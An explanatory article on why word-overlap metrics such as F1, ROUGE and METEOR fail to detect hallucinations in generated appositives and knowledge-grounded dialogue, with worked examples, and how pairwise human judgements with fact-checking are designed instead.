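# Why automatic metrics for generated text miss hallucinations, and how human pairwise judgements are used instead

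## Appositives, factual dialogue and two ways of scoring them

Programs that write prose, such as news summarisers and chatbots, can produce hallucinations, which are fluent, plausible statements that are false or have no support in the source they should rest on. To compare two programs, researchers usually score each one by counting the words its output shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. The formulas for this, called overlap metrics, include unigram F1, METEOR and ROUGE, and they take very little computation.

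A sentence can share many words with a true one and still be false, though, so a program can match more words while making more false claims. Some research groups therefore also ask people to compare two outputs, check the claims on the web, and say which output has no false ones. Researchers have tried both kinds of score on writing short descriptions of people and organisations, and on replying in conversations where the replies should contain facts.

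### Short descriptions of names

An appositive is a noun phrase placed beside a name to identify who or what it refers to. *The ApposCorpus* (Kementchedjhieva, Lu and Tetreault, 2020) begins with a news sentence about a board's new executive director, "Natalie Jaresko, former Minister of Finance in Ukraine". Few people outside Ukraine know the name, and the appositive suggests why a board might want her. Because the sentence is still grammatical without the appositive, it is easy to turn ordinary news into a test by removing the phrase, giving a program the remaining text and asking it to fill the gap.

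Kang, Logan and colleagues (2019) introduced the task in *PoMo*, calling it "post-modifier generation". They took sentences from the New York Times, CNN and the Daily Mail and used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to find noun phrases attached to a person's name. They looked up each person in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and kept the example only if the facts listed for that person covered at least 30% of the content words in the phrase. This left 231,057 examples about 57,966 people. A program receives the sentence with the phrase removed, the sentence before it and the list of facts, and has to choose the relevant facts and put them into words.

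Choosing which facts to include is hard because the choice depends partly on the rest of the sentence. In a sentence about Noam Chomsky's work with antiwar groups, the journalist described him as "the Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor and antiwar activist", which combines a general fact with one that suits the story. Another example describes Barack Obama as "a father of two girls", which is not the main fact about him but is relevant because the sentence is about his support for the #MeToo movement. More than half of the phrases in the dataset combine two or more facts, and the average length is 5.8 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

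PoMo made the task easier than a journalist's real job because every sentence needed an appositive and Wikidata always held at least some of the facts for it. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues removed both simplifications by adding sentences that need no appositive, where the correct output is empty, and by keeping appositives whether or not Wikidata had the matching fact. Wikidata usually didn't have it. Depending on the language and the type of name, only 21% to 35% of the appositives shared even one content word with a Wikidata fact. For the rest, a program has to find the fact somewhere else, such as in what it learned during training, or make something up.

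Their corpus is also broader, with text in English, Spanish, German and Polish. It covers organisations as well as persons, except in Polish, where there were too few examples of organisations. The training examples, about 1.17 million in English alone, were extracted automatically from Wikipedia. The test examples come from news, with 1,000 for each language and type of name, and hired annotators checked their appositives by hand. Across all these subsets, appositives average 3.08 tokens, little more than half the PoMo figure.

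### Conversations that carry facts

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) is the standard dataset for knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which replies draw on a source of facts. Paid volunteers were paired online. One, the "apprentice", is curious about a topic and chats freely, while the other, the "wizard", plays the expert. Before each reply, the wizard sees Wikipedia passages that a search system has retrieved using the topic and the last two turns, with about 61 candidate sentences per turn. The wizard clicks the most relevant sentence and then writes a reply, and is told to work the sentence into something engaging rather than parrot it.

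In one conversation the apprentice is a lifeguard. The wizard clicks a sentence saying that lifeguard services in some areas also carry out mountain rescues, and replies enthusiastically that they have heard this. The dataset stores both the reply and the clicked sentence, so a later researcher can compare a program's reply with either. In 6.2% of turns the wizard chose the option "no sentence used".

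The full collection contains 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The aim is for a program to take the wizard's role. Dinan and colleagues set aside two groups of dialogues for testing. "Test Seen" has new conversations on 533 topics that also occur in the training data, while "Test Unseen" covers 58 topics that do not. The unseen topics are a harder test of knowledge because the program cannot rely on facts from training conversations about the same topic.

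Researchers can give the model the Wikipedia sentences or withhold them. Xu, Namazifar and colleagues (2023) withheld them in *KILM* to test what facts a model had stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also cite earlier work by Dziri and colleagues, who found that many of the human wizards' replies contain hallucinations. A metric that scores replies by their similarity to the wizards' will therefore sometimes give a higher score to a reply that repeats a mistake.

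### Two meanings of one word

The number of hallucinations in the wizards' replies depends on the definition used. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a summary of it says 2021. They call it extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, in which case it may well be true. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) instead use the word for plausible-looking statements that are factually incorrect.

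The field never settled on one meaning of "hallucination". Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed current tests for it and found that the tests define and measure hallucination in substantially different ways. They note that a statement can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other, because it can be true without support in the source, or fully supported by the source and still false.

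Using two names is therefore safer. Reference faithfulness means that a given reference or source supports everything in the output. Factual correctness means that what the output says is true. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) turn these into exact rules for answers to questions, treating each answer as a set of separate claims. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support even one claim. Under the correctness rule, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable claim, such as a date, name or number, is false.

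In one example from Valjakka and colleagues, the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, the reference is "Blue", and a program answers that it is blue, specifically cerulean. The answer breaks the faithfulness rule because "cerulean" isn't in the reference, but it passes the correctness rule because the detail is true. A false extra detail would fail both rules, as in their example "Paris, founded in 1887", an answer about the capital of France. "I am not sure" passes the correctness rule because it asserts nothing false, even though it is little help to the person asking.

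The right rule depends on the task. A summary of a medical record should be faithful to that record. The reader of a news story wants to know whether Jaresko really was finance minister, and it hardly matters whether a particular reference text mentions it. The same is mostly true of conversation. Later in the lifeguard dialogue, the wizard admits to not being a very strong swimmer, which no Wikipedia sentence supports but which does no harm. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, raters counted text as "not hallucinated" in both tasks if it was factually correct.

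### A formula or a reader

Scoring by formula needs only the output and the reference, and gives the same number every time. For the conversations, Dinan and colleagues used unigram F1, which is based on the single words the two texts share, and Xu and colleagues used ROUGE, a family of metrics from summarization research. For appositives, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used F1 along with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, and METEOR, which also accepts matching stems and synonyms. Anyone can rerun such a test on thousands of outputs, but the calculation does not check the output against the facts. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) describes overlap metrics as standard for judging similarity of content and adds that they do not measure factual correctness. Using them as a guide to truth assumes that an output which resembles a true sentence will usually be true as well.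 This assumption sometimes holds. *ListQA* (2026), a test of short factual answers in list form, found fairly good agreement between a word-overlap rule and human graders.

The alternative is to ask people. They can grade one output at a time, as when the volunteers who chatted with Dinan and colleagues' programs rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. Or they can make a pairwise judgement, also called an A/B test, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same context and picks the one that better meets a criterion such as fluency, fit with the sentence, or truth. Raters who judge truth from general impressions, without looking anything up, will miss many hallucinations, because hallucinations are by definition plausible. Checking takes time and money, and two careful raters with the same web pages in front of them will still sometimes disagree.

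### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two raters agree is a poor way to measure their reliability, because some of the agreement is luck. If each of them tossed a fair coin for every item, as in the illustration in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

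Suppose two people label 100 replies, each marks 50 as hallucinated, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "hallucinated" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "fine", which makes 0.5. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If hallucinations are rare and each person marks only 10 of the 100, but they still agree on 90, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The lower figure is fairer, because both people marked only 5 of the 15 replies that either of them marked.

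In a real case close to the first example, two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), for a kappa of 0.81. Kappa can also measure agreement between a person and a formula, by treating every output that scores below a chosen cut-off as hallucinated and comparing those labels with the person's.

### What makes these tasks hard to score by formula

An appositive is so short that one wrong word can make it false. Changing "Finance" to "Justice" in the description of Jaresko leaves five of the six words matching the reference but makes the phrase false. Shuster and colleagues saw the same problem in conversation, where a single wrong token can make a response incorrect. Their opening example is a larger failure of the same type. GPT-3, then a leading language model, described Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, as a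 former Go champion who worked at Google DeepMind. Cho himself pointed out the false statements.

Word-overlap metrics can also penalise short phrases that are true. If the reference for Obama is "a father of two girls" and a program writes "the 44th US president", the program's description is true but shares no words with the reference. An editor might well prefer the reference in a sentence about #MeToo, but for its relevance rather than its accuracy.

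A line of conversation can have many good replies. The wizard talking to the lifeguard could have clicked a sentence about first-aid training instead of the one about mountain rescues, and written an equally true reply with few of the same words. The dataset records only the reply this wizard happened to write, which is a weak standard for judging others. Dinan and colleagues found that, on unseen topics, simply repeating the other speaker's last line scored a unigram F1 of 13.7 out of 100, almost as high as the 14.0 scored by a trained model without access to Wikipedia. The best of their models that had to pick its own Wikipedia sentence scored 17.4.

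The early experiments on both tasks used models that are very small by the standards of 2026. The appositive studies of 2019 and 2020 used LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Shuster and colleagues worked mostly with models of around 400 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues with two versions of a model called BART, at 139 million and 406 million. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The question about the formulas is still relevant, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined it with newer models. Valjakka and colleagues collected answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used much stronger ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ROUGE on answers from large language models and lists sensitivity to response length among the metric's weaknesses. This matters more for a chatbot that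 answers in paragraphs than for a program that fills a three-word gap.

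## What word-overlap formulas can and cannot register

Overlap metrics are simple enough to calculate by hand, and calculating them for a few true and false sentences shows most of what they miss.

### Unigram F1

Unigram F1 starts from the number of matches, meaning words that the output and the reference have in common. Precision is the share of the output's words that match, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match. A program could get perfect precision by writing a single safe word, or perfect recall by writing out a dictionary, so F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. With $m$ matches, an output of $o$ words and a reference of $r$ words:

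$$P = \frac{m}{o}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{o+r}$$

The last form contains only the number of matches and the two lengths. The score therefore does not depend on word order or on which words in the output fail to match.

Implementations differ slightly in what they count. The AI company Hugging Face adapted its code from the dialogue toolkit ParlAI. This code converts all text to lower case, drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and counts a word that occurs twice in both texts as two matches. For appositives, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues also left out stopwords, very common words such as "of" and "in".

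If the reference is "former Minister of Finance in Ukraine" and a program writes "former Minister of Finance in Poland", five of the six words in each phrase match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83. Without "of" and "in", three of four words match and F1 is 0.75. Either score would be excellent on this task, even though the program's phrase puts Jaresko in the wrong government.

### ROUGE and METEOR

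Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for scoring summaries. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. Lin's original version divided the matches by the length of the reference, which gives recall. Current software usually reports F1 too, and the F1 form of ROUGE-1 is almost the same as unigram F1. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, precision is $L/o$, recall is $L/r$, and their harmonic mean is $2L/(o+r)$. For the Poland phrase $L$ is 5, so the score is 0.83 again.

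METEOR is more elaborate. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed it for machine translation, partly because BLEU, the standard metric at the time, does not measure recall directly. The calculation begins with an alignment that pairs each word with at most one word in the other text, in three stages:

1. Pair words that are identical.
2. Among the words left over, pair those with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
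3. Among the words still left, pair those that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists as synonyms.

Each stage picks the largest possible set of pairs. If several sets tie for largest, it picks the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross when their words appear in a different order in the two texts.

Precision and recall then come from the number of paired words, but METEOR weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. A penalty for scattered matches follows. The program groups the paired words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. In the example that Banerjee and Lavie give, the output is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference has the extra word "then" after "president". That makes six matches in two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". With $c$ chunks and $m$ matches:

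$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}, \qquad \text{Penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3, \qquad \text{Score} = F_{mean}\,(1-\text{Penalty})$$

The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no two matched words are neighbours in both texts. For the Poland phrase, $F_{mean}$ is 0.83 and the five matches form one chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1/5)³ = 0.004 and the final score is still 0.83. Without the cube, the penalty would be 0.1 and the score 0.75.

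### Six descriptions of one person

Jaresko was finance minister from December 2014 to April 2016. She was born in Illinois and ran an investment firm before she took office. Six ways of describing her in March 2017, when she joined the board, get these scores against the reference:

| Description | True? | F1 | F1 without stopwords | ROUGE-L | METEOR (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| former Minister of Finance in Poland | no | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
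| Minister of Finance in Ukraine | no | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| former Minister of Finance in Ukraine and Olympic swimmer | no | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| former Minister of Finance in Ukraine and investment banker | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| former Finance Minister of Ukraine | yes | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| American-born investment banker | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every false description scores higher on METEOR than two of the three true ones. On plain F1, no true description scores higher than a false one, and the best only ties with one.

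Much of this comes from counting every word equally. Getting the country wrong loses one match out of six, the same as writing "for" instead of "of". Leaving out "former" makes the description false, since she had been out of office for almost a year, yet it lowers the score even less than naming the wrong country, because a missing word lowers recall but not precision. Dropping stopwords helps somewhat, raising "former Finance Minister of Ukraine" to the perfect score it deserves. But "former" and "Ukraine" still have equal weight, and an error in either can make a description false.

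The swimmer and banker examples each add three words that aren't in the reference, and their scores are identical in every column, although Jaresko was a banker and was never an Olympic swimmer. METEOR barely penalises either, because extra words lower only precision, which has a tenth of the weight. One would expect errors like the swimmer example from a program that has learned the main fact about someone and makes up a second.

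True descriptions score badly when their wording differs from the reference. "American-born investment banker" scores zero, as random letters would. "Former Finance Minister of Ukraine" means the same as the reference, but METEOR scores it below the false description that names Poland. All five of its words match, but they fall into four chunks, which brings the penalty to 0.5 × (4/5)³, or 0.256. ROUGE-L also lowers its score because of the word order.

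Synonym matching could in principle give credit for some true alternatives to the reference wording, but it checks word meanings, not whether the text is true. METEOR pairs two words if any sense of one is a synonym of any sense of the other, which Banerjee and Lavie call "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm". WordNet lists "president" and "chairman" as synonyms because both can mean the person who presides over meetings. A program that calls a company's chairman its president would therefore get a match, even if someone else is the president. No list of synonyms can connect "investment banker" with "Minister of Finance", because these are two different facts about the same person.

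METEOR has these weaknesses partly because it was designed to evaluate translations. A translation and its reference should both express the content of the same foreign sentence, so a difference in wording is often a sign of a mistake. But two appositives can state entirely different facts and both be correct.

### The later version of METEOR

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used a newer version of METEOR. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes this version, which adds a fourth kind of match, for paraphrases of one or more words. The software treats two English phrases as possible paraphrases if both translate the same foreign phrase in a set of translated texts. It also gives content words more weight than function words, which it defines as words that each account for more than one in a thousand words in a large body of text. In the English version, a content word counts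 three times as much as a function word, a synonym counts as 0.8 of an exact match, and a stem or paraphrase match counts as 0.6.

The fixed numbers of 2005 became adjustable parameters:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{PR}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R}, \qquad \text{Penalty} = \gamma\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{\beta}$$

The original formula is the case where α is 0.9, γ is 0.5 and β is 3. Denkowski and Lavie chose new values that made the scores agree as closely as possible with human rankings of translations. They pooled about 101,000 of these judgements from eight language pairs to set "universal" values for languages without rankings of their own.

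For Jaresko the change makes little difference. With the English settings (α = 0.85, γ = 0.6, β = 0.2), only exact matches counted, and "of" and "in" treated as function words, the Poland phrase scores 0.44 and "former Finance Minister of Ukraine" scores 0.40. The universal settings raise the scores to 0.77 and 0.73, but the false Poland phrase still scores slightly higher.

### Replies about Thierry Henry

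Conversation poses a different problem because the texts are longer and the reference is often vague. Shuster and colleagues print several replies to an apprentice who says that the footballer Thierry Henry is a favourite player. The human wizard wrote "He was good. he is a retired French professional footballer", which is nine words without the article "a".

BART, without access to Wikipedia, replies "Yes, he is a great player" and adds "He was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams". Henry is French and was born in 1977. RAG-Token, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia before replying, writes "I love him too! He was born in 1977 and is a French professional ...". Another retrieval model, FiD-RAG, gives the same birth year and calls him the current manager of the club Monaco. The table also includes three invented replies for comparison and uses ParlAI's method of counting words.

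| Reply | Words | Matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (false year and country) | 17 | 4 | 0.31 |
| RAG-Token (correct) | 18 | 5 | 0.37 |
| RAG-Token with 1977 changed to 1931 | 18 | 5 | 0.37 |
| FiD-RAG (correct when the Wikipedia copy was made) | 17 | 5 | 0.38 |
| "He was good." | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| "He was good. He was born in 1931." | 8 | 4 | 0.47 |

F1 is higher for the two retrieval models than for BART here, but by less than 0.08, and for reasons that have little to do with Henry's life. BART's four matches are "he" twice, "is" and "was", so its score would drop to zero if stopwords were removed. RAG-Token gains from matching "French" and "professional". The human reply gives no birth year, so RAG-Token's 1977 matches nothing, and replacing it with 1931 would leave the score unchanged.

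Word-overlap formulas can't check claims that the human-written reference doesn't cover, which is probably the most serious problem for factual conversation. The more a program adds to what the human wrote, the more of its claims go unchecked. The easiest way to get a high score is to say very little. The reply "He was good" scores higher than every model in the table, and it still scores higher than the correct replies when a false birth year is added.

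The FiD-RAG reply's claim that Henry manages Monaco was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made, but false by the time they published, because he had left. The reply's score didn't change, since the reference doesn't mention Monaco.

Stock phrases can score surprisingly well across whole datasets, as parroted lines did for Dinan and colleagues. In *Understanding and adding metrics*, a guide to ParlAI, Roller tests a program that answers every line of everyday conversation with "how may i help you ?". Its average F1 is 11.63 out of 100, while BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 90 million parameters, gets 13.45 on the same data.

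### Knowledge F1 and Rare F1

Shuster and colleagues knew that common words inflate F1, and they proposed two repairs. Knowledge F1 keeps the formula but changes the text on the other side. It compares the output with the Wikipedia passage that the human wizard relied on, and ignores what the wizard then wrote:

$$\text{Knowledge F1} = \frac{2m_k}{o+k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of words in the passage and $m_k$ is the number of matches with it. Knowledge F1 is meant to reward using the relevant facts, whereas ordinary F1 rewards any word overlap with the human's response, including chit-chat.

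Rare F1 again compares the model's output with the human reply, but counts only infrequent words. These are the words in the lower half of the cumulative frequency distribution of all the human messages in the dataset, or roughly those left after removing the most common words that together make up half of the running text. Excluding the common words would remove all four of BART's matches in the Henry example. Rare F1 also works on any dataset, whereas Knowledge F1 needs a record of which passage the human used.

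Neither Rare F1 nor Knowledge F1 compares claims. Rare F1 still depends on the human reply, so 1977 and 1931 score the same if the human mentioned no year. Knowledge F1 can distinguish them only if the passage contains the year, and even then the year is one word among many. Passages in Wizard of Wikipedia average about 27 words, so each match in an 18-word reply adds 2/(18 + 27), or about 0.04, to the score. A reply that repeats "French", "professional" and "footballer" but gets the year wrong will score much higher than one that matches only the correct year.

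Knowledge F1 gives no credit for a true fact from Wikipedia that is outside the given passage. A program that pasted in the passage would score 100, while Shuster and colleagues calculate that the human wizards' replies score only 35.9. On a second dataset, CMU_DoG, in which people chat about films using Wikipedia articles, the human replies score 5.21. BART scores 6.6 on it without seeing any article, which suggests that a low Knowledge F1 on this dataset is almost useless for judging whether a reply is informed.

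Word-overlap formulas reward copying, so a model can score well with replies that do not fit the conversation. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, tested a model called CTRL, whose training favours overlap with the passage. Its replies scored 51.3 on ROUGE-L against the passage, compared with 36.1 for the human replies. But two linguists judged 42% of its replies "uncooperative", meaning that the passage supported them but they did not fit the conversation. Most of these replies had copied large pieces of the passage, sometimes all of it.

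Researchers still use overlap with a source as a stand-in for hallucination. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six language models summarise eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology, with seven kinds of prompt. They scored the 336 summaries against the abstracts with ROUGE, METEOR and measures of semantic similarity. Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract in the prompt raised word overlap significantly, even when they picked the sentences at random. They take this as a sign that prompts can affect hallucination. It may be, but a model that sees a sentence twice could also copy more of it, which would raise the scores whether or not the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

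### When the reference is false

So far the reference has been true. If it is false, a program even loses points for correcting it.

Dziri and colleagues audited Wizard of Wikipedia to find out how often the human replies go beyond their sources. Two linguists compared 200 randomly chosen replies from the training data with the passages the wizard had seen. They classed 19.7% as wholly hallucinated and 42.3% as partly hallucinated, 62% in total. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but also usable with more than two raters) of 0.89. Crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 replies and classed 74.4% as wholly or partly hallucinated, with a lower kappa of 0.75.

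These figures measure faithfulness to the reference, not factual correctness, so they do not show that 62% of the human replies contain factual errors. Opinions and personal experiences, such as people saying what they like, account for 50.9% of the hallucinations in the dataset. The rest includes extra facts, and the audit does not separate the true ones from the false ones.

The human wizard's replies are poor references for a chatbot. In one conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard claims to "absolutely love to surf" and adds a detail from the passage about riding a wave. Scored against that reply, a program's answer "I love to surf" gets an F1 of 0.30, while "I am a bot and cannot surf" gets 0.14. The false answer scores higher because F1 measures only word overlap with the reference.

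Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, tried to fix the references. They hired crowdworkers to go through 5,649 of the conversations and rewrite any wizard reply that the passage did not support. The new replies had to paraphrase the passage rather than copy from it, and admit ignorance if it held no answer. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies, 21,447 in all. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's lines, mostly because these no longer followed from the wizard's new replies. Three new workers checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful; the figure for the original replies was 20.9%.

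In the surfing conversation, a faithful rewrite lowers the Knowledge F1 score. A later passage states that "Waves suitable for surfing are primarily found in the ocean", and adds that lakes and rivers can have them too. The original wizard invents a hidden cove nearby and says that such waves are mainly in "the Pacific ocean". The rewritten reply drops the cove and the Pacific, and offers lakes and rivers as an alternative to ocean waves. By the ParlAI word count, the original scores 0.33 against the passage and the rewrite scores 0.27. The original copies nine words in order and adds "Pacific", which changes the claim. Scored alone, the copied clause would get 0.50 without "Pacific" and 0.49 with it.

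Cleaner references do not make the formulas reliable either. FaithDial reports results for two versions of Google's T5, one trained on the original replies and one on the rewritten replies, with the rewritten replies as references for both. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first version's replies and 23.2% of the second's, but ROUGE rose only from 32.9 to 33.9. Word overlap with the passage should have risen too, but it fell slightly, from 61.7 to 59.2. Of the T5 versions that the raters judged, the one with the fewest hallucinations (19.9%) had the lowest overlap with the passage, at 55.8.

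Some of that is by design, since the workers were told to paraphrase and the models learned to do the same. It is also not true of every model. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the new training data raised ROUGE from 18.3 to 33.4, while the share of replies that an automatic classifier flagged as unfaithful fell from 60.1% to 5.8%. For a model called DoHA, ROUGE fell from 32.3 to 31.8, while the flagged share fell from 53.2% to 4.9%. Similar improvements in faithfulness can come with a big rise in ROUGE, a tiny rise or a small drop.

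### Where overlap works

All of these problems shrink when the answer is short and has only one reasonable wording. If the question is what year Henry was born, a program that writes "1977" scores 1 and a program that writes "1931" scores 0. A one-word answer contains no other matching words that could raise the score of a wrong answer, and no other true fact would answer the question. Reading comprehension tests with short answers are close to this case. The official script for one such test, SQuAD 2.0, computes both F1 and exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is the same after ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. AllenNLP's *squad* reproduces the script's functions. The answers in ListQA are also of this type.

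Exact match would reject the wrong answer "former Minister of Finance in Poland", which F1 accepts, but it would also reject the correct answer "former Finance Minister of Ukraine". It therefore suits dates and names better than descriptions.

Another remedy is to collect several references and keep the best score, as METEOR, the SQuAD script and the ParlAI code all do. If a second journalist had described Jaresko as an "American-born investment banker", that phrase's score would rise from 0 to 1. This can credit true alternatives that some reference writer thought of, but it does nothing about false statements. The best score can never be lower than the score against the first reference, so the Poland phrase still gets at least 0.83 however many references one adds. Banerjee and Lavie had four reference translations for every sentence, but Wizard of Wikipedia normally has one human reply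 per turn.

Averages over a whole test are more reliable than single scores because chance differences in wording partly cancel out. In Banerjee and Lavie's test on Chinese-to-English translation, METEOR's correlation with human ratings of quality was 0.964 for whole systems but only 0.331 for individual sentences. The differences cancel out as long as the programs being compared differ from the references in similar ways. If one program has learned to paraphrase, writes longer replies, or adds more facts, its average will drop whether its facts are right or wrong.

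## How a pairwise test with fact-checking is set up

Xu and colleagues trained BART further on Wikipedia text in which a short description followed a name, such as "American comic book publisher" after "DC Comics". They called this training KILM, for "Knowledge Injection into Language Models". To find out whether it made BART hallucinate less, they had people compare what the model wrote before and after the training, and look up the claims on the web.

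### From random items to three judgements

The researchers first drew items at random, so that nobody could pick examples that suited the new model. They took 50 from each of four groups of appositives (people and organisations, in news and in Wikipedia) and 100 from each of the two Wizard of Wikipedia test sets.

Both versions of BART then completed every item. A rater saw the context once, with the two outputs in shuffled order. Both models were given the same contexts because some names are much easier than others, and a model that happened to get the famous ones would look more truthful than it is. Shuffling hides which model wrote which output. It also ensures that a rater who tends to favour the first output will favour each model about equally often.

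Raters answered three separate questions about each pair. For appositives, the questions were whether the text was an appositive, which output suited the context, and whether the text was free of hallucination. For conversation, they were whether the reply was fluent, whether it contained checkable facts ("informativeness"), and whether it was free of hallucination. A single question about overall quality would have mixed these up, because a true description may not suit the context and raters can prefer a fluent false reply to a clumsy true one.

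Raters could answer "A", "B", "both" or "neither". For the hallucination question, they had to search the internet before choosing. Each comparison got three judgements, so that one careless search could not decide the result. That makes 600 judgements per task. Xu and colleagues describe the raters as experts fluent in English, from several Asian countries. They don't say whether they averaged the three judgements or took a majority vote. If two of the three raters pass an output, a vote counts it as a full success, while an average counts it as two-thirds of one.

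### What the four answers record

Xu and colleagues report a "winning rate" for each model and count ties as wins for both. The name suggests a contest. On the hallucination question, though, it is simply the share of a model's outputs in which raters found nothing false, because each of the four answers gives a yes/no label to each output. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| Answer | Output A | Output B | Pairs |
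|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | passes | fails | 20 |
| "B" | fails | passes | 30 |
| "both" | passes | passes | 10 |
| "neither" | fails | fails | 40 |

With $n$ for the number of pairs that got each answer and $N$ for the total, the not-hallucinated rates are:

$$\text{Rate}_A = \frac{n_A + n_{both}}{N} = \frac{20+10}{100} = 30\%, \qquad \text{Rate}_B = \frac{n_B + n_{both}}{N} = \frac{30+10}{100} = 40\%$$

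Only "both" can count as a tie under this rule. If "neither" also gave each model a win, every pair would produce at least one win, and the two models' win rates would add up to at least 100%. For people in the news, the published rates add up to 70.3%, so at least 29.7% of the judgements must have been "neither".

Suppose raters had to name a winner, and the 50 undecided pairs split evenly. Model A would get 45% and model B 55%. The gap is still 10 points, because it depends only on the pairs in which exactly one output is false. But the result no longer shows that both models wrote something false in 40 pairs. If all 50 undecided pairs had been "both", the forced-choice result would still be 45% to 55%, while the not-hallucinated rates would be 70% and 80%. A newspaper might consider using a program that is right 80% of the time, with an editor checking, but would be unlikely to consider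 one that is right 40% of the time.

An even split is also an optimistic assumption, because a rater who has to choose between two false phrases will probably use some other criterion, such as which one reads better.

Yes/no labels also lose information. If one phrase gets a year wrong and the other invents a whole career, both fail, and the answer "neither" doesn't show that the second is much worse. A forced choice could show this difference if raters chose by the size of the error.

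Since the four answers amount to two separate labels, researchers could also show the outputs one at a time. With pairs, though, the rater reads the context only once, can often check both phrases with a single search about Jaresko, and, if strict, is strict with both models. But raters may start comparing the phrases instead of checking each one, and accept a doubtful phrase because the one beside it is absurd.

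### Choosing the better of two conversations

Forced choice makes more sense for qualities that have no fixed standard. People can usually say which of two conversations they would rather have had, even though nobody can say what share of conversations is "engaging". *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) uses this idea. A rater sees two whole conversations side by side, each between a model and a person, with the person's lines in grey. The rater then answers one question, such as which speaker is more knowledgeable, and has to pick one of the two. The test uses whole conversations because a rater cannot tell from a single reply whether a model keeps repeating itself, which people dislike.

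To choose the wording, the researchers tried 13 questions on pairs in which one speaker was clearly better, with about 20 answers for each question. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of raters gave the most common answer. Agreement rose to 86.7% when they asked which speaker was interesting and began the question with "If you had to say one of these speakers is interesting and one is ...".

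Li and colleagues also screened the raters. Each rater's first pair compared a conversation between two people with one involving a weak model, and they discarded all the work of anyone who did not prefer the human conversation. As a further check, they compared a model with itself, and the results were close to 50–50. A fact-checking test could screen raters in a similar way by starting each one on a pair with a known answer, such as a true appositive and a false one that raters would need to search to catch.

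However, ACUTE-Eval has two weaknesses as a test of truth. Raters don't look anything up, so the question about knowledge measures how knowledgeable a speaker seems, and a model that confidently invents facts could do well. The result is also purely relative, so two models would tie at 50–50 whether both were always right or both were always wrong.

### Giving raters the evidence

Searching is slow, and two raters may find different pages. Some researchers therefore hand raters the evidence.

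In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested a dialogue model that draws on a knowledge graph, a database of three-part facts such as "The Ref, starred actors, Judy Davis". Raters saw the conversation so far, the relevant facts and a single reply, and labelled the reply "faithful" or "hallucinated". If they labelled it hallucinated, they also said whether it contradicted the facts, went beyond them, or did both. Three people labelled each of 100 replies per model.

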